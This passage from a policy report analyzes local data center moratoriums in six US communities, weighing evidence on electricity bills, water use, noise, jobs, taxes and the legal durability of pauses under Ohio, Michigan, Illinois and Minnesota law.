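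Researchers at Rutgers University asked whether data centers were raising household bills in New Jersey. In *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?*, Tuvel (2026) answers "mostly not yet." The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) found no statistically significant effect at the level of utility territories, where rates are set.

The table gives these estimates in dollars. For the national studies, it uses the average US home's monthly bill, which is about $160 at the July 2026 price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour.

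| Study | Estimated change in a monthly household bill |
|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | About $10 lower |
| New Jersey State Policy Lab | From $2.00 lower to $0.35 higher, with no clear effect |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, reported by Nordqvist | About $1.50 higher |
| MIT, reported by EconoTimes | About $3 higher |

Residents who blamed data centers for most of the recent rise in their bills were probably wrong, at least judging by the national average. Storm repairs, wildfire costs, aging equipment and natural gas prices have also pushed rates up. But supporters cannot promise lower bills either, since only one of these four studies found a clear reduction.

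Deep Green's proposed project in Lansing was too small for its effects to be detectable in any of the studies. Its 24 megawatts would have been about 0.1% of the 21.3 gigawatts that data centers added nationally between 2015 and 2024. The MIT results suggest that Lansing, which has a city-owned utility, had less reason for concern than Ravenna, Ohio, where the utility, FirstEnergy, is investor-owned and the state has deregulated generation.

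The Harvard and Pennsylvania team found no discernible price increase from data centers owned by the major technology companies, but did find one from colocation centers. If that pattern held locally, Microsoft's campus in Lowell Township would be less of a concern for bills than a smaller building with many tenants. But the difference may come from the contracts or locations in the sample, so it is not a good reason to approve Microsoft's campus without close scrutiny.

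### Why Ravenna had the most reason to worry

Ravenna is the only one of the six places on PJM's grid. The other five belong to a neighboring grid operator, MISO. Utilities in PJM pass on to customers what its capacity auctions pay power plants for being available. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024 to $329 for 2026, according to Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review supported by Google's charitable arm. For each kilowatt of demand at peak times, the increase comes to:

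($329 − $29) × 365 ÷ 1,000 = about $110 a year

A home that uses 2 kilowatts at those times would pay about $18 more a month if its utility passed on the full increase, far more than any of the national estimates. The Rutgers researchers compared places within New Jersey, which is also in PJM, so their comparison would not show a cost that PJM spreads over everyone. This helps explain their answer of "mostly not yet."

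Leo Diamantis, who brought up the auction prices at Ravenna's April meeting, was largely right. PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by 5.2 gigawatts before the auction for 2027, almost entirely because of data centers, and the auction fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reserve target. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, also attributes part of an earlier price jump to growing demand, primarily from data centers.

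But Ravenna's pause could do almost nothing about this. If Ray Harner's project would have drawn 32 MW, it would have accounted for 0.6% of the 5.2-gigawatt increase. Ravenna's residents will help pay for the rest wherever in PJM the data centers are built.

The same is true of the electricity market. In *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modeled which power plants would run each hour with and without data centers. They estimate that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally by 2025 and by 15% in northern Virginia. In their preferred scenario, the national effect reaches 12.3% by 2028. Trade between regions spreads the increase to places with few data centers, so Carver's residents may pay a little more even if no data center opens there.

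Household bills will not rise by the same percentages, because wholesale power is only one part of a bill. The model in Kay and colleagues' original March version covered fuel and other running costs but left out the spreading of fixed costs. That spreading is the main reason Watten and his coauthors found lower rates, so both findings can be true.

### Who pays for the new power lines

How regulators divide costs may matter as much as the total. A data center usually pays for its direct connection to the grid, but utilities often classify the larger upgrades behind it as improvements for everyone, which lets them charge all customers. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that found customers in seven PJM states, including Ohio, were billed $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centers. They also describe the risks of confidential discounts for large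 users and of power plants built for data centers that never arrive.

On the other side, their review cites a study of utilities in four states, which found that a typical 100 MW data center paid about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. Shared among a million customers, that surplus would save each about $3.40 a year. The saving depends on regulators making the data center pay for its own grid upgrades in advance.

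Oregon requires utilities to charge data centers a different electricity rate from other industries, and Delaware paused new connections above 25 MW while it wrote a special rate for large users. In September 2026, the U.S. House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would only have states "consider" making large users responsible for the costs they cause, according to NPR's *AI data centers* (2026). More than 300 organizations have joined a White House pledge to protect ratepayers, but the company announcements that EconoTimes reviewed don't include household bills from before and after.

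City councils and county boards mostly do not set electricity rates, so a pause is a poor way to control them. Lansing is a partial exception because the city owns its utility, and the research suggests that Deep Green's promises on rates and infrastructure were the right ones to ask for.

### The 5,000 gallons a minute in Champaign

Arguments about water often mix up three quantities. Withdrawn water is what a data center takes from a well, river or water main. Consumed water is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. Circulated water flows through the cooling pipes repeatedly, so a building can circulate thousands of gallons a minute while consuming very little.

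In April 2026, CU-CitizenAccess reported that the University of Illinois's National Petascale Computing Facility used up to 5,000 gallons of water a minute on days with high loads, and that large data centers consumed water at much higher rates. At a constant rate, that would be:

5,000 × 60 × 24 = 7.2 million gallons a day

That is more than a water plant of Ravenna's class can treat in a day for an entire city. The building cannot consume anything like that much, because it does not produce enough heat. Clayco's *NCSA Petascale Computing Facility*, a page by the company that built it, gives an electrical capacity of 24 MW. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2,400 kilojoules, so at full power the most water the building's heat could evaporate is:

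24,000 kilojoules per second ÷ 2,400 = 10 kilograms per second, or about 160 gallons a minute

To evaporate 5,000 gallons a minute, the building would need to give off about 750 MW of heat.

The figure makes sense as circulation. Durbin (2013), in *Liquid-Cooled Systems Commissioning Lessons Learned*, put the peak cooling load of the supercomputer then in the building at more than 3,500 tons. A ton of cooling removes 12,000 British thermal units (BTU) of heat an hour, and a flow of one gallon a minute absorbs about 500 BTU an hour for each degree Fahrenheit it warms. The water would therefore warm by:

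3,500 × 12,000 ÷ (5,000 × 500) = about 17°F

That is an ordinary temperature rise for a chilled water system. According to NCSA's *The National Petascale Computing Facility*, the building also draws on the campus's chilled water network, which means much of the water is cooled again and reused.

A student thesis also suggests that the building did not consume 5,000 gallons of water a minute, or 7.2 million gallons a day. In *Design of an Improved Blue Waters Supercomputer Cooling System*, Hernando López de Toledo calculated that his redesign would save more than 14 million liters (about 3.7 million gallons) a year. If the building had consumed 7.2 million gallons a day, the annual savings would have equaled about half a day's use, and he probably would not have presented them as a benefit.

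The facility's cooling towers evaporate water to remove heat. If evaporation removed all the heat at full power, the towers would lose about 230,000 gallons a day, plus the water that operators drain to prevent mineral buildup. That is a lot for one building, but the reported figure is about 30 times as high.

### How much water the proposed data centers would need

Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 liters of water, which gives a rough ceiling on water use for the other projects. Champaign County's draft limit of 0.2 liters is less than a seventh of that, so it would prevent data centers from using evaporation for most of their cooling.

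| Project | Power | If evaporation removed all the heat | With the planned cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Green, Lansing | 24 MW | 230,000 gallons a day | About 4,500 gallons a day |
| Harner's building, Ravenna | 32 MW, the likely reading | 300,000 gallons a day | No figure published |
| Microsoft, Lowell Township | 100 MW, based on opponents' estimate | 950,000 gallons a day | About 9,000 gallons a day |

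The planned water use figures for Lansing and Lowell Township come from comparisons with 15 and 30 homes, at 300 gallons per home. These figures are believable for a sealed loop with air-cooled chillers, because such a system consumes almost no water once it is full.

Will Hollingsworth was right to ask in Ravenna whether a closed loop avoids environmental harm. The loop only carries heat away from the servers, and the building still has to release that heat. A cooling tower releases it by evaporating water, even though the loop is sealed. Air-cooled chillers save water but generally need more electricity, and the power plants that supply it may evaporate water somewhere else.

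In Ravenna, 300,000 gallons a day would be about 6% of the most a Class 3 water plant can treat. It would push the plant into a higher class only if the city were already close to the limit, so the upgrade Amy Michael warned about was possible but far from certain. Evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when residents are watering their lawns. A town should ask how much water a data center would use on the hottest day of the year as well as over the whole year.

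### Noise and low-frequency sound

Few measurements have been published from the areas around comparable data centers, and the six governments apparently had none of their own. In Ravenna, Bob Finney suggested going to listen to a data center, which was more than most officials proposed.

In open air, sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If a group of chillers produced 60 decibels at 250 feet, a neighbor would hear about 48 at 1,000 feet, the distance under dispute in Champaign County, and about 34 at a mile. On a quiet rural night, 34 decibels can be audible, so Amy Young's claim that low-frequency noise could travel more than a mile is plausible. Wind, hills and buildings can change these levels a lot.

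Ten times as many identical chillers raise the noise level by about 10 decibels, so a distance that protects neighbors from a small data center may be too short for a large campus. The county's draft sensibly lets the board require more than 1,000 feet.

Low-frequency hum is harder to regulate than higher-pitched noise. Walls and air block it less, and the usual decibel scale gives it little weight, taking 26 decibels off the reading at 63 hertz. A data center could pass an ordinary noise limit and still keep people awake, so a good ordinance would set a separate limit for low frequencies.

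Most of the health evidence concerns noise from sources other than data centers. Long exposure to road and aircraft noise disturbs sleep, and researchers have linked it to heart disease. A loud hum at night would probably disturb sleep too. The evidence that inaudible low-frequency sound causes illness is much weaker.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Both sides were roughly right about jobs because they counted different ones. Building a data center employs many people for a year or two, but running it employs few. Illinois's investment report estimated 4,000 to 8,000 construction-related jobs statewide, according to CU-CitizenAccess. If those jobs all came from the 27 data centers in the state's incentive program, the average would be about 150 to 300 each.

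These figures make it hard to believe Jordan Mueller's warning that Champaign County's pause would jeopardize thousands of jobs. No company had applied to build there, and thousands of jobs would be a large share of the state's total. Kevin Sage had a better argument, because workers who depend on temporary jobs need a steady supply of projects, which many pauses at once could interrupt.

The number of permanent jobs does not rise in proportion to the money invested. Deep Green expected 15 permanent jobs from a $120 million building, or $8 million per job. In Ravenna, Michael estimated two or three workers, which was probably too low for a 32 MW data center but would fit a small backup service.

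Research on state incentives has produced similar findings. According to Kay and colleagues' summary, Gargano and Giacoletti (2025) found that incentives change where companies build data centers but do not bring a matching increase in local technology jobs. Columbia Scanner's *Data centers target rural communities for lower costs* (2026) describes another study that contradicted local promises of many tech jobs.

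### Tax revenue and property values

The tax argument is much stronger in a small place than in a large one. Microsoft's campus could bring Lowell Township, which has between 5,001 and 10,000 people, about $3 million a year, or $300 to $600 per resident. Deep Green's payment of $1 million a year would have been worth about $9 per resident in Lansing. In Minneapolis, the extra tax from the Sleep Number building comes to about $4 per resident.

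These sums shrink if the government gives some of the money back. CU-CitizenAccess reported that 37 states offer data centers tax exemptions. Illinois has a program that exempts them from sales tax, and the state's general sales tax rate is 6.25%. CU-CitizenAccess listed a benefit of 6.25% of the investment, or $15.6 million on a $250 million project, among the ways data centers could boost tax revenue in Illinois, but that amount is almost certainly what the company saves.

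The state's estimate of nearly $1 billion in tax benefits works out to $125,000 to $250,000 per construction job, if the tax and job figures cover the same projects. Illinois officials argue that the program pays for itself by attracting activity that would otherwise go elsewhere. Gargano and Giacoletti found that incentives change where companies build, which supports part of this argument but does not show that the program pays for itself. Some of the 27 data centers would probably have come to Illinois anyway. Champaign County therefore had a reasonable basis for refusing in October to offer tax breaks to hyperscale data centers.

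Tax revenue may also fail to cover what residents pay in other ways. Kay and colleagues report that Benetton and colleagues (2023) found that cryptocurrency mining raised retail electricity prices and that local fiscal gains offset only part of the cost. This is directly relevant to Ravenna's Bitcoin mine, but a data center full of expensive servers may bring in more tax than a mine.

There is little good evidence on property values. Farm Action, a campaign group, argues in *Data Center Boom Leaves Rural America Shouldering the Costs* that developers drive farmland prices beyond what farmers can afford. This could plausibly happen in places like Champaign County, where higher prices would help landowners who want to sell but hurt young farmers who want to buy. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber expect disputes over sites to become more concentrated in the country's least densely populated communities,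 where more of the land is farmland.

Noise and the sight of a data center could lower nearby house prices, while new tax revenue could raise them across the whole town. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger in towns like these six, so a council has reason to doubt any precise figure for the change in prices.

### Do pauses drive investment away?

Business groups in Lansing and Minneapolis said that a pause discourages investors. Miklian's county data provide the best available test of this claim. The adjusted gap in construction starts was small enough to be due to chance, but the data cannot show whether a company that avoided one town would have built there without the pause.

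The research on incentives gives some indirect support to the business groups, because companies that move for a tax break might also move to avoid a pause. But Kay and colleagues describe access to electricity as a primary consideration in choosing a site, and a grid connection can take years. A company already facing a three-year wait for power may lose little from a six-month pause if it expects workable rules afterward.

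By the same reasoning, a pause should matter more to a small project in an existing building that already has enough power, such as Harner's old factory or an office tower in downtown Minneapolis. Minneapolis exempted most such projects, but Ravenna's pause covers even a small backup center. The warning about lost investment therefore deserved more weight in Ravenna than it received, though the amount at stake was probably modest.

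Joliet and Yorkville, Illinois, approved data center campuses of 795 and 1,037 acres before the governor stopped new tax incentive agreements in July, so the approvals don't show how developers respond to losing incentives. CU-CitizenAccess reported in April that the cities had approved the campuses despite the state's pause on incentives, but the pause had not yet taken effect.

If a pause turns a company away, the data center will probably be built somewhere else. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that building data centers in different places would do little to reduce their total environmental footprint, which depends on how many get built. A pause can protect a town from noise or a strain on its wells, but it is unlikely to reduce national emissions.

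### Do pauses win better terms?

Supporters often say that a pause gives a town time to bargain. The two clearest improvements in the six cases, Deep Green's contractual promises in Lansing and Microsoft's promise to forgo tax abatements in Lowell Township, came without a pause. Both companies needed a rezoning, which officials already had the power to refuse.

A pause should help more in Carver and Ravenna, where officials did not have that assurance. Neither had finished its rules by early December, so it is too soon to know whether they will benefit from waiting.

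Aurora's pause led to strict rules, but those rules only secure better terms if developers accept them. If every developer stays away, the rules are closer to a ban. A fair test would compare the agreements that similar towns signed with and without a pause, but no such study seems to exist. Champaign County could provide a small first piece of evidence in 2027 if one of the companies that asked about land there applies under the new ordinance.

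## Whether the pauses stand up to legal challenge

Apparently, no developer had sued any of the six governments over a pause by early December 2026, but developers had challenged pauses nearby. In October, the Ohio Supreme Court sided with Lordstown, a village about 20 miles east of Ravenna. A lawsuit led Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, to exempt a project from its pause, and the lawyer for Logan County, Illinois, declared a pause there invalid. Whether a pause survives a legal challenge depends mainly on state law and on how far along the developer was before the vote.

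### Where the power to pause comes from

Minnesota gives its cities the clearest authority to impose a pause. Under section 462.355 of state law, a city can adopt an interim ordinance if it is studying its land-use rules, has authorized a study, or has scheduled a hearing on new rules. The purpose must be "protecting the planning process and the health, safety and welfare of its citizens." The ordinance can restrict or prohibit any use for up to one year after it takes effect. Carver and Minneapolis therefore had firm authority, provided they carried out their studies.

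The same law limits extensions. The council must hold a hearing 15 to 30 days before the pause expires and adopt written findings. It can extend the pause for up to 120 days after another agency completes a legally required review, or after another legally required process ends. A city that had no comprehensive plan when it adopted the pause can extend it by up to a year. A city cannot extend a pause because its study is behind schedule.

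Minnesota cities also have 60 days, with limited extensions, to decide a written zoning request. If a city misses the deadline, the request is automatically approved. A pause cannot extend that deadline for an application that arrived before the pause took effect, so the city can still refuse the application but can't leave it undecided for a year.

In Ohio, the power to impose a pause comes from home rule. Article XVIII of the state constitution gives cities and villages "all powers of local self-government" and lets them adopt local regulations that do not conflict with general state laws, so Ravenna's council did not need a statute that mentions moratoriums. Neighboring Ravenna Township lacks this constitutional power and can do only what state law allows townships to do.

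Pauses in Michigan are less certain to survive a challenge. The Michigan Zoning Enabling Act provides for an interim zoning ordinance only while a community prepares its first one. It has no provision for pausing one land use in a place that already has zoning, such as Lansing or Lowell Township. Lansing can cite its general powers as a home rule city, but a township has a weaker claim. It is safer to adopt a pause with the notice and hearings that a zoning amendment requires, because a judge may decide that suspending part of a zoning ordinance amounts to amending it.

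Champaign County has the narrowest powers of the six communities. Cook County is the only Illinois county with home rule, and Article VII of the state constitution gives the others "only powers granted to them by law." State law lets those counties adopt and amend zoning after a hearing before a zoning board of appeals, but it does not expressly mention pauses. Cities with more than 25,000 people, including Bloomington, get home rule automatically unless their voters reject it, so Bloomington's two-year extension is a poor model for Champaign County.

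### When a developer can insist on the old rules

A pause usually cannot stop a developer with a vested right to the old rules. Buying land or meeting with city staff is rarely enough to create that right. Beyond that, the four states differ a lot.

| State | What a developer generally needs for a vested right |
|---|---|
| Ohio | A proper permit application, filed while the old rules were in force |
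| Illinois | Substantial spending in good faith, with a permit or a sound reason to expect one |
| Minnesota | Substantial progress on the development |
| Michigan | A permit and substantial construction |

Michigan is the hardest state for developers. In *City of Lansing v. Dawley* (1929), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a building permit did not protect an owner who had not begun substantial construction, so a developer in Lansing would have to get a permit and start building. Ohio is the easiest. A developer in Ravenna could in principle protect its project with paperwork alone, which is why a few days could matter there.

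### What officials mean when they say they cannot ban data centers

Officials who say communities cannot ban data centers usually mean that a ban might lose in court, and the source of that risk varies by state. In Michigan, it is a statute under which a zoning ordinance cannot have the effect of "totally prohibiting the establishment of a land use" if someone shows a need for that use in the community or the surrounding area. The statute makes exceptions for unlawful uses and for places with no suitable site. Catherine Mullhaupt's warning that Michigan municipalities cannot ban data centers is therefore sound as general advice, though a developer would still have to prove the need.

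In 2025, Saline Township's board refused a rezoning for the 1,400 MW campus now under construction there. The developer sued, claiming that the township was illegally excluding data centers, and the township settled on terms that let the project go ahead.

No state law gives Champaign County clear authority to ban an otherwise lawful industry. In Carver, City Attorney Dave Anderson thought a ban was possible but would need care. Ohio's home rule cities have more freedom to try a ban, but they still need a reason that a judge would accept. In March, a planner advised Lordstown officials to determine the health, safety and general welfare issues before prohibiting data centers (Tribune Chronicle, 2026).

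A pause is much easier to justify. The city only has to show that it lacks suitable rules and needs a reasonable time to write them, which was plainly true in most of the six places. It does not have to prove that data centers cause harm. The justification weakens over time, because a city that has done no work can no longer say it is using the pause to plan.

Federal law also favors short pauses. The US Constitution requires a government to pay for private property it takes, and a rule that destroys all of a property's value can count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that 32 months of building pauses around Lake Tahoe were not automatically a taking, because land can recover its value when a pause ends. But the justices suggested that a pause of more than one year might deserve "special skepticism," which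 probably helps explain why so many data center pauses last exactly 365 days.

An owner who can't build a data center can usually build something else, so the takings argument is fairly weak even against a ban. Developers have put more effort into claims about fairness. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes federal lawsuits across the country in which developers say local pauses expressly target them and violate their right to due process. A pause on a whole class of buildings is easier to defend against that claim if no company was waiting for approval when the council voted.

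### Lordstown and the unfinished application

In October 2025, Bristolville 25 Developer sent Lordstown a draft site plan for four three-story data centers on industrial land. The company had promoted the project as bringing $10.8 million for the village's water system and 120 full-time jobs, according to The Vindicator (2025). Lordstown's zoning allowed data centers on the site at the time.

The next day Kellie Bordner, the village's planning and zoning administrator, replied that the council had already given a proposed ban its second reading. Her office could not proceed until the council decided, according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026). The council passed the ban on November 3. Bristolville asked the Ohio Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that compels officials to perform a legal duty.

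The village then improved its legal position. While the case was pending, the council repealed the ban and proposed a pause in its place. Village of Lordstown's *January 5 2026 Public Hearing* (2026) describes the pause as a halt of up to 180 days on issuing permits and on receiving or processing applications. The council adopted the pause in January and later extended it through the end of 2026.

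Because a temporary measure had replaced the ban, the justices had to consider only that measure. Village Solicitor Matt Ries had said of the ban that a court might rule for either the village or the data center, according to The Vindicator's *Lordstown bans future data centers* (2025).

The case depended on the steps in Lordstown's permit process. A developer first shares its plans with village officials and the village engineer, who comment on any deficiencies. The planning and zoning commission then votes on a final site plan, and the developer can apply for a zoning permit only after the commission approves that plan. Bristolville had submitted a draft for the first step. According to WFMJ's *Lordstown*, the village argued in court that a developer gets no vested right until it has met all the requirements for a permit.

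Bristolville relied on two older decisions. In *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), a case about an apartment complex, the court held that an owner secures the right to a building permit "upon the filing of the application for the permit." In *State ex rel. Fairmount Center Co. v. Arnold* (1941), a city passed an emergency ordinance that would have blocked a commercial building after the owner's first permit expired. The court ordered the city to grant a new permit because the city had not followed its own process for changing the zoning.

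On October 20, 2026, the justices unanimously ruled that Bristolville had misapplied both cases. Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026) explains that the company had not completed the preliminary steps needed to apply for a permit, so the village did not have to consider its proposal. If it had completed them, its arguments might have created a duty to act.

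That last point limits the ruling a good deal. The court did not overturn *Gibson*, so an Ohio developer with a complete permit application still has a strong case against a later pause. The justices also did not decide whether Lordstown's original ban was lawful. The decision is therefore a narrower precedent than Mayor Jackie Woodward described when she said it "allows each community to decide what they want" (The Vindicator, *High court supports Lordstown leaders on data center*, 2026).

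The reasoning also gives local officials an advantage they could abuse. Before the council had passed the ban, Bordner's office declined to start the review, and the company then lost because it had not finished that review. A city that requires enough preliminary steps could keep a developer's rights from ever vesting.

Deadlines in a city's own code are one protection against this. In *State ex rel. Kmart Corp. v. City of Westlake Planning Commission* (1994), the Ohio Supreme Court held that Westlake's planning commission had a duty under the local zoning code to decide on a development plan within 60 days. In a city with a similar deadline, a data center developer might do better than Bristolville did.

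Another Ohio case involves a longer pause, of 18 months. K-Nova II, a data center developer, asked the same court to make the village of Commercial Point process and vote on its site plan despite the pause, Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court* reports. After the Lordstown ruling, K-Nova's best argument would be that it had completed every step the village required. The length of the pause could also help, but probably less.

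### Logan County's pause and its own lawyer

In May 2026, the board of Logan County, in central Illinois, approved a 12-month pause while Hut 8 was proposing a $5 billion data center near the village of Latham. The state's attorney then declared the pause invalid. Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*, reported in July that county officials could vote on land-use applications for the project as soon as August.

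An Illinois state's attorney is an elected prosecutor who also advises and represents the county. The declaration was not a court ruling and does not bind Champaign County. But it mattered almost as much in Logan County as a judge's order would have, because a county board would struggle to defend a pause in court after its own lawyer had rejected it.

Someone challenging a pause by an Illinois county without home rule can argue either that the county board skipped a required step, such as the zoning board hearing, or that the state never gave counties the power to suspend applications. Champaign County has a good answer to the first argument because that hearing took place before the final vote on its pause.

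Careful procedure would not help if a judge decided that counties lack the power to impose a pause. To avoid that ruling, Champaign County would have to argue that its authority to amend zoning includes the authority to suspend part of it temporarily. The argument is reasonable, because a county can hardly plan for a new use if applicants can lock in the old rules while it writes new ones, but it is weaker than having a statute like Minnesota's.

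Champaign County is also safer in practice because it had no application to refuse. In Logan County, a company with a $5 billion project had a strong incentive to contest the pause. A dispute in Champaign County would become much more likely if a company tried to file an application before April 2027.

### Eagan and the argument about electricity

Eagan Capital, which owns a data center in Eagan, Minnesota, sued the city on June 15, 2026. The company alleges that the city has no authority to impose a temporary suspension, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026). That claim looks weak in its broadest form because state law expressly allows interim ordinances.

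The company's more specific argument is that Eagan cannot set a 20 MW threshold because, its lawyers say, the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission has "exclusive authority to regulate electricity demand." The commission sets rates and terms of service for major utilities such as Xcel Energy, which is different from deciding which buildings can go near homes. A city can fairly use megawatts to measure how large and disruptive a data center will be.

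Still, the argument is not frivolous, and a threshold in square feet would avoid it. Champaign County's draft ordinance includes a test in megawatts, so the county's lawyers have some reason to follow the Eagan case, although a Minnesota ruling would not bind an Illinois court.

The city describes the dispute differently, saying its staff found trailer-mounted chillers installed and operating without the required permits. In May the council denied Eagan Capital an interim use permit because, the city says, the proposed use was not lawful under the property's existing zoning. If that is right, the council might have denied the permit even without a pause, and a judge could decide much of the case without ruling on the pause.

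MPR News reported that Eagan Capital wanted $50,000 in damages. The amount could be much higher, because Minnesota's court rules require plaintiffs with larger claims to state only that they seek more than $50,000. As of early July, the city said it would "vigorously defend" its pause. The pause expires in February 2027. After that, the company would have little use for an order ending it, but a claim for damages could continue.

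### Inver Grove Heights and the $20 million risk

Inver Grove Heights paused a project that was already under way, the step lawyers most often warn against. QLevr, a Florida-based developer, wanted to build a 55,000-square-foot data center on Carmen Avenue East, and residents who opposed the project backed the pause. In July, QLevr sued in Dakota County District Court. It said that it had followed the zoning rules for a permitted use and that the city then changed course "at the eleventh hour" with a measure designed to stop its project.

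City officials said losing the case could cost at least $20 million, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights data center project exempted from city moratorium* (2026). That is about $550 for each of the city's roughly 36,000 residents. QLevr's lawyers offered to drop the case without payment if the city excluded the project from the pause, and the council agreed on September 14.

Council member Tony Scales had voted for the pause but then voted for the exemption. "I really struggle with the idea of continuing this fight," he said. He expected the city to pay a lot of money and get the data center anyway. The building was exempt from the pause but not yet approved, since the council still had to consider its site plan. The pause stayed in force for everyone else.

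The city might have won. Minnesota courts have ruled both for and against cities whose pauses were prompted by a single project. In *Medical Services v. City of Savage* (1992), the Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled against a city that had used a pause to stop one infectious waste facility. In *Pawn America Minnesota v. City of St. Louis Park* (2010), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a pause on pawnshops even though one company's plans had prompted it. St. Louis Park had authorized a genuine study, and its pause applied to every new pawnshop.

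One project can therefore prompt a lawful pause in Minnesota, but stopping that project cannot be the pause's only purpose. Inver Grove Heights's case was helped by the fact that its pause applied citywide. The timing and the public campaign against QLevr would have helped the company. Scales's decision was sensible given the $20 million at stake and the uncertain result, though it leaves other cities without a ruling to guide them.

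The remedies sought help explain why Lordstown kept fighting and Inver Grove Heights did not. Bristolville asked for an order to review its plan, so Lordstown risked little more than legal fees and having to do the review. QLevr's claim threatened Inver Grove Heights' budget, and a small city may give in to a claim like that even if it has the better legal argument.

### How secure are the pauses in the six places?

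Carver's pause looks the most secure. It rests on an explicit statute and applies citywide, and no company could say that the council had singled it out. Its main legal weakness is that it expires in spring 2027. If the study is unfinished by then, the council cannot simply vote for more time, because none of the grounds for an extension is likely to apply. Erin Smith has suggested that the study might take 18 months, which would be too long to finish before the pause expires.

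Ravenna's pause looks strong against a legal challenge from Ray Harner, the only known potential challenger. He had not even filed a draft plan, so he was further from a vested right than Bristolville.

Ravenna's procedure is easier to criticize than Lordstown's. Lordstown held three readings on its ban and a public hearing on its pause, while Ravenna introduced and passed its pause in one evening. The *Fairmount Center* decision shows that Ohio judges can reject an emergency ordinance if a city ignored its own process for changing the zoning. Ravenna could reply that it only suspended approvals and did not rezone anything. The city would be wise to hold a full hearing before any extension in 2027.

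Residents might also be able to force a referendum on Ravenna's permanent rules, even if the council adopts them as emergency legislation. In a 2026 case from Ashville, the Ohio Supreme Court ordered the village's fiscal officer to send the county board of elections a referendum petition on an agreement with a data center developer. She had refused because the council had passed the agreement as emergency legislation, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*.

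Lansing's pause is short, there was no applicant for it to harm, and Michigan makes it hard for a developer to get a vested right. The main doubt is whether the city followed the required procedure. The Zoning Enabling Act requires a planning commission hearing for zoning amendments, but the draft apparently went from a council committee to a council hearing without one. A developer could argue that the pause was in effect a zoning amendment. The city could answer that it used its general powers and placed the pause in a separate chapter of its code.

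A 182-day pause would probably expire before a judge ruled, so nobody had much reason to bring that case. An extension in January would make a lawsuit more worthwhile, especially if a company owned an industrial site by then. The council could reduce the risk by sending the extension through the planning commission and publishing the work it has done so far.

Champaign County has followed the most careful procedure, but its authority to impose a pause is the least certain. The size threshold, the task force's public meetings and the detailed draft ordinance support its claim that it is using the pause to plan. An extension would be harder to defend than the original one-year pause, so the county has a strong legal reason to finish by April.

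Apparently no one challenged the Minneapolis pause before it ended. Under Minnesota's rules, a developer who applied on November 23, in the gap after the pause, could insist on a decision within 60 days, by January 22, unless the city extended the deadline. The council could still adopt its new ordinance on December 17 and judge the application under that, which reduces the risk from the gap. If the December vote fails and the city imposes a second pause on the same subject, opponents could argue that the city is evading the limits on extending a pause.

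Lowell Township has no pause in place, and Microsoft has no vested right there because it still needs the rezoning. The legal danger would come from barring data centers from the entire township, as Saline Township's experience suggests. Adopting the advisory committee's draft would reduce that danger, even if the board then turned Microsoft down, provided the new rules left a realistic site for a data center.
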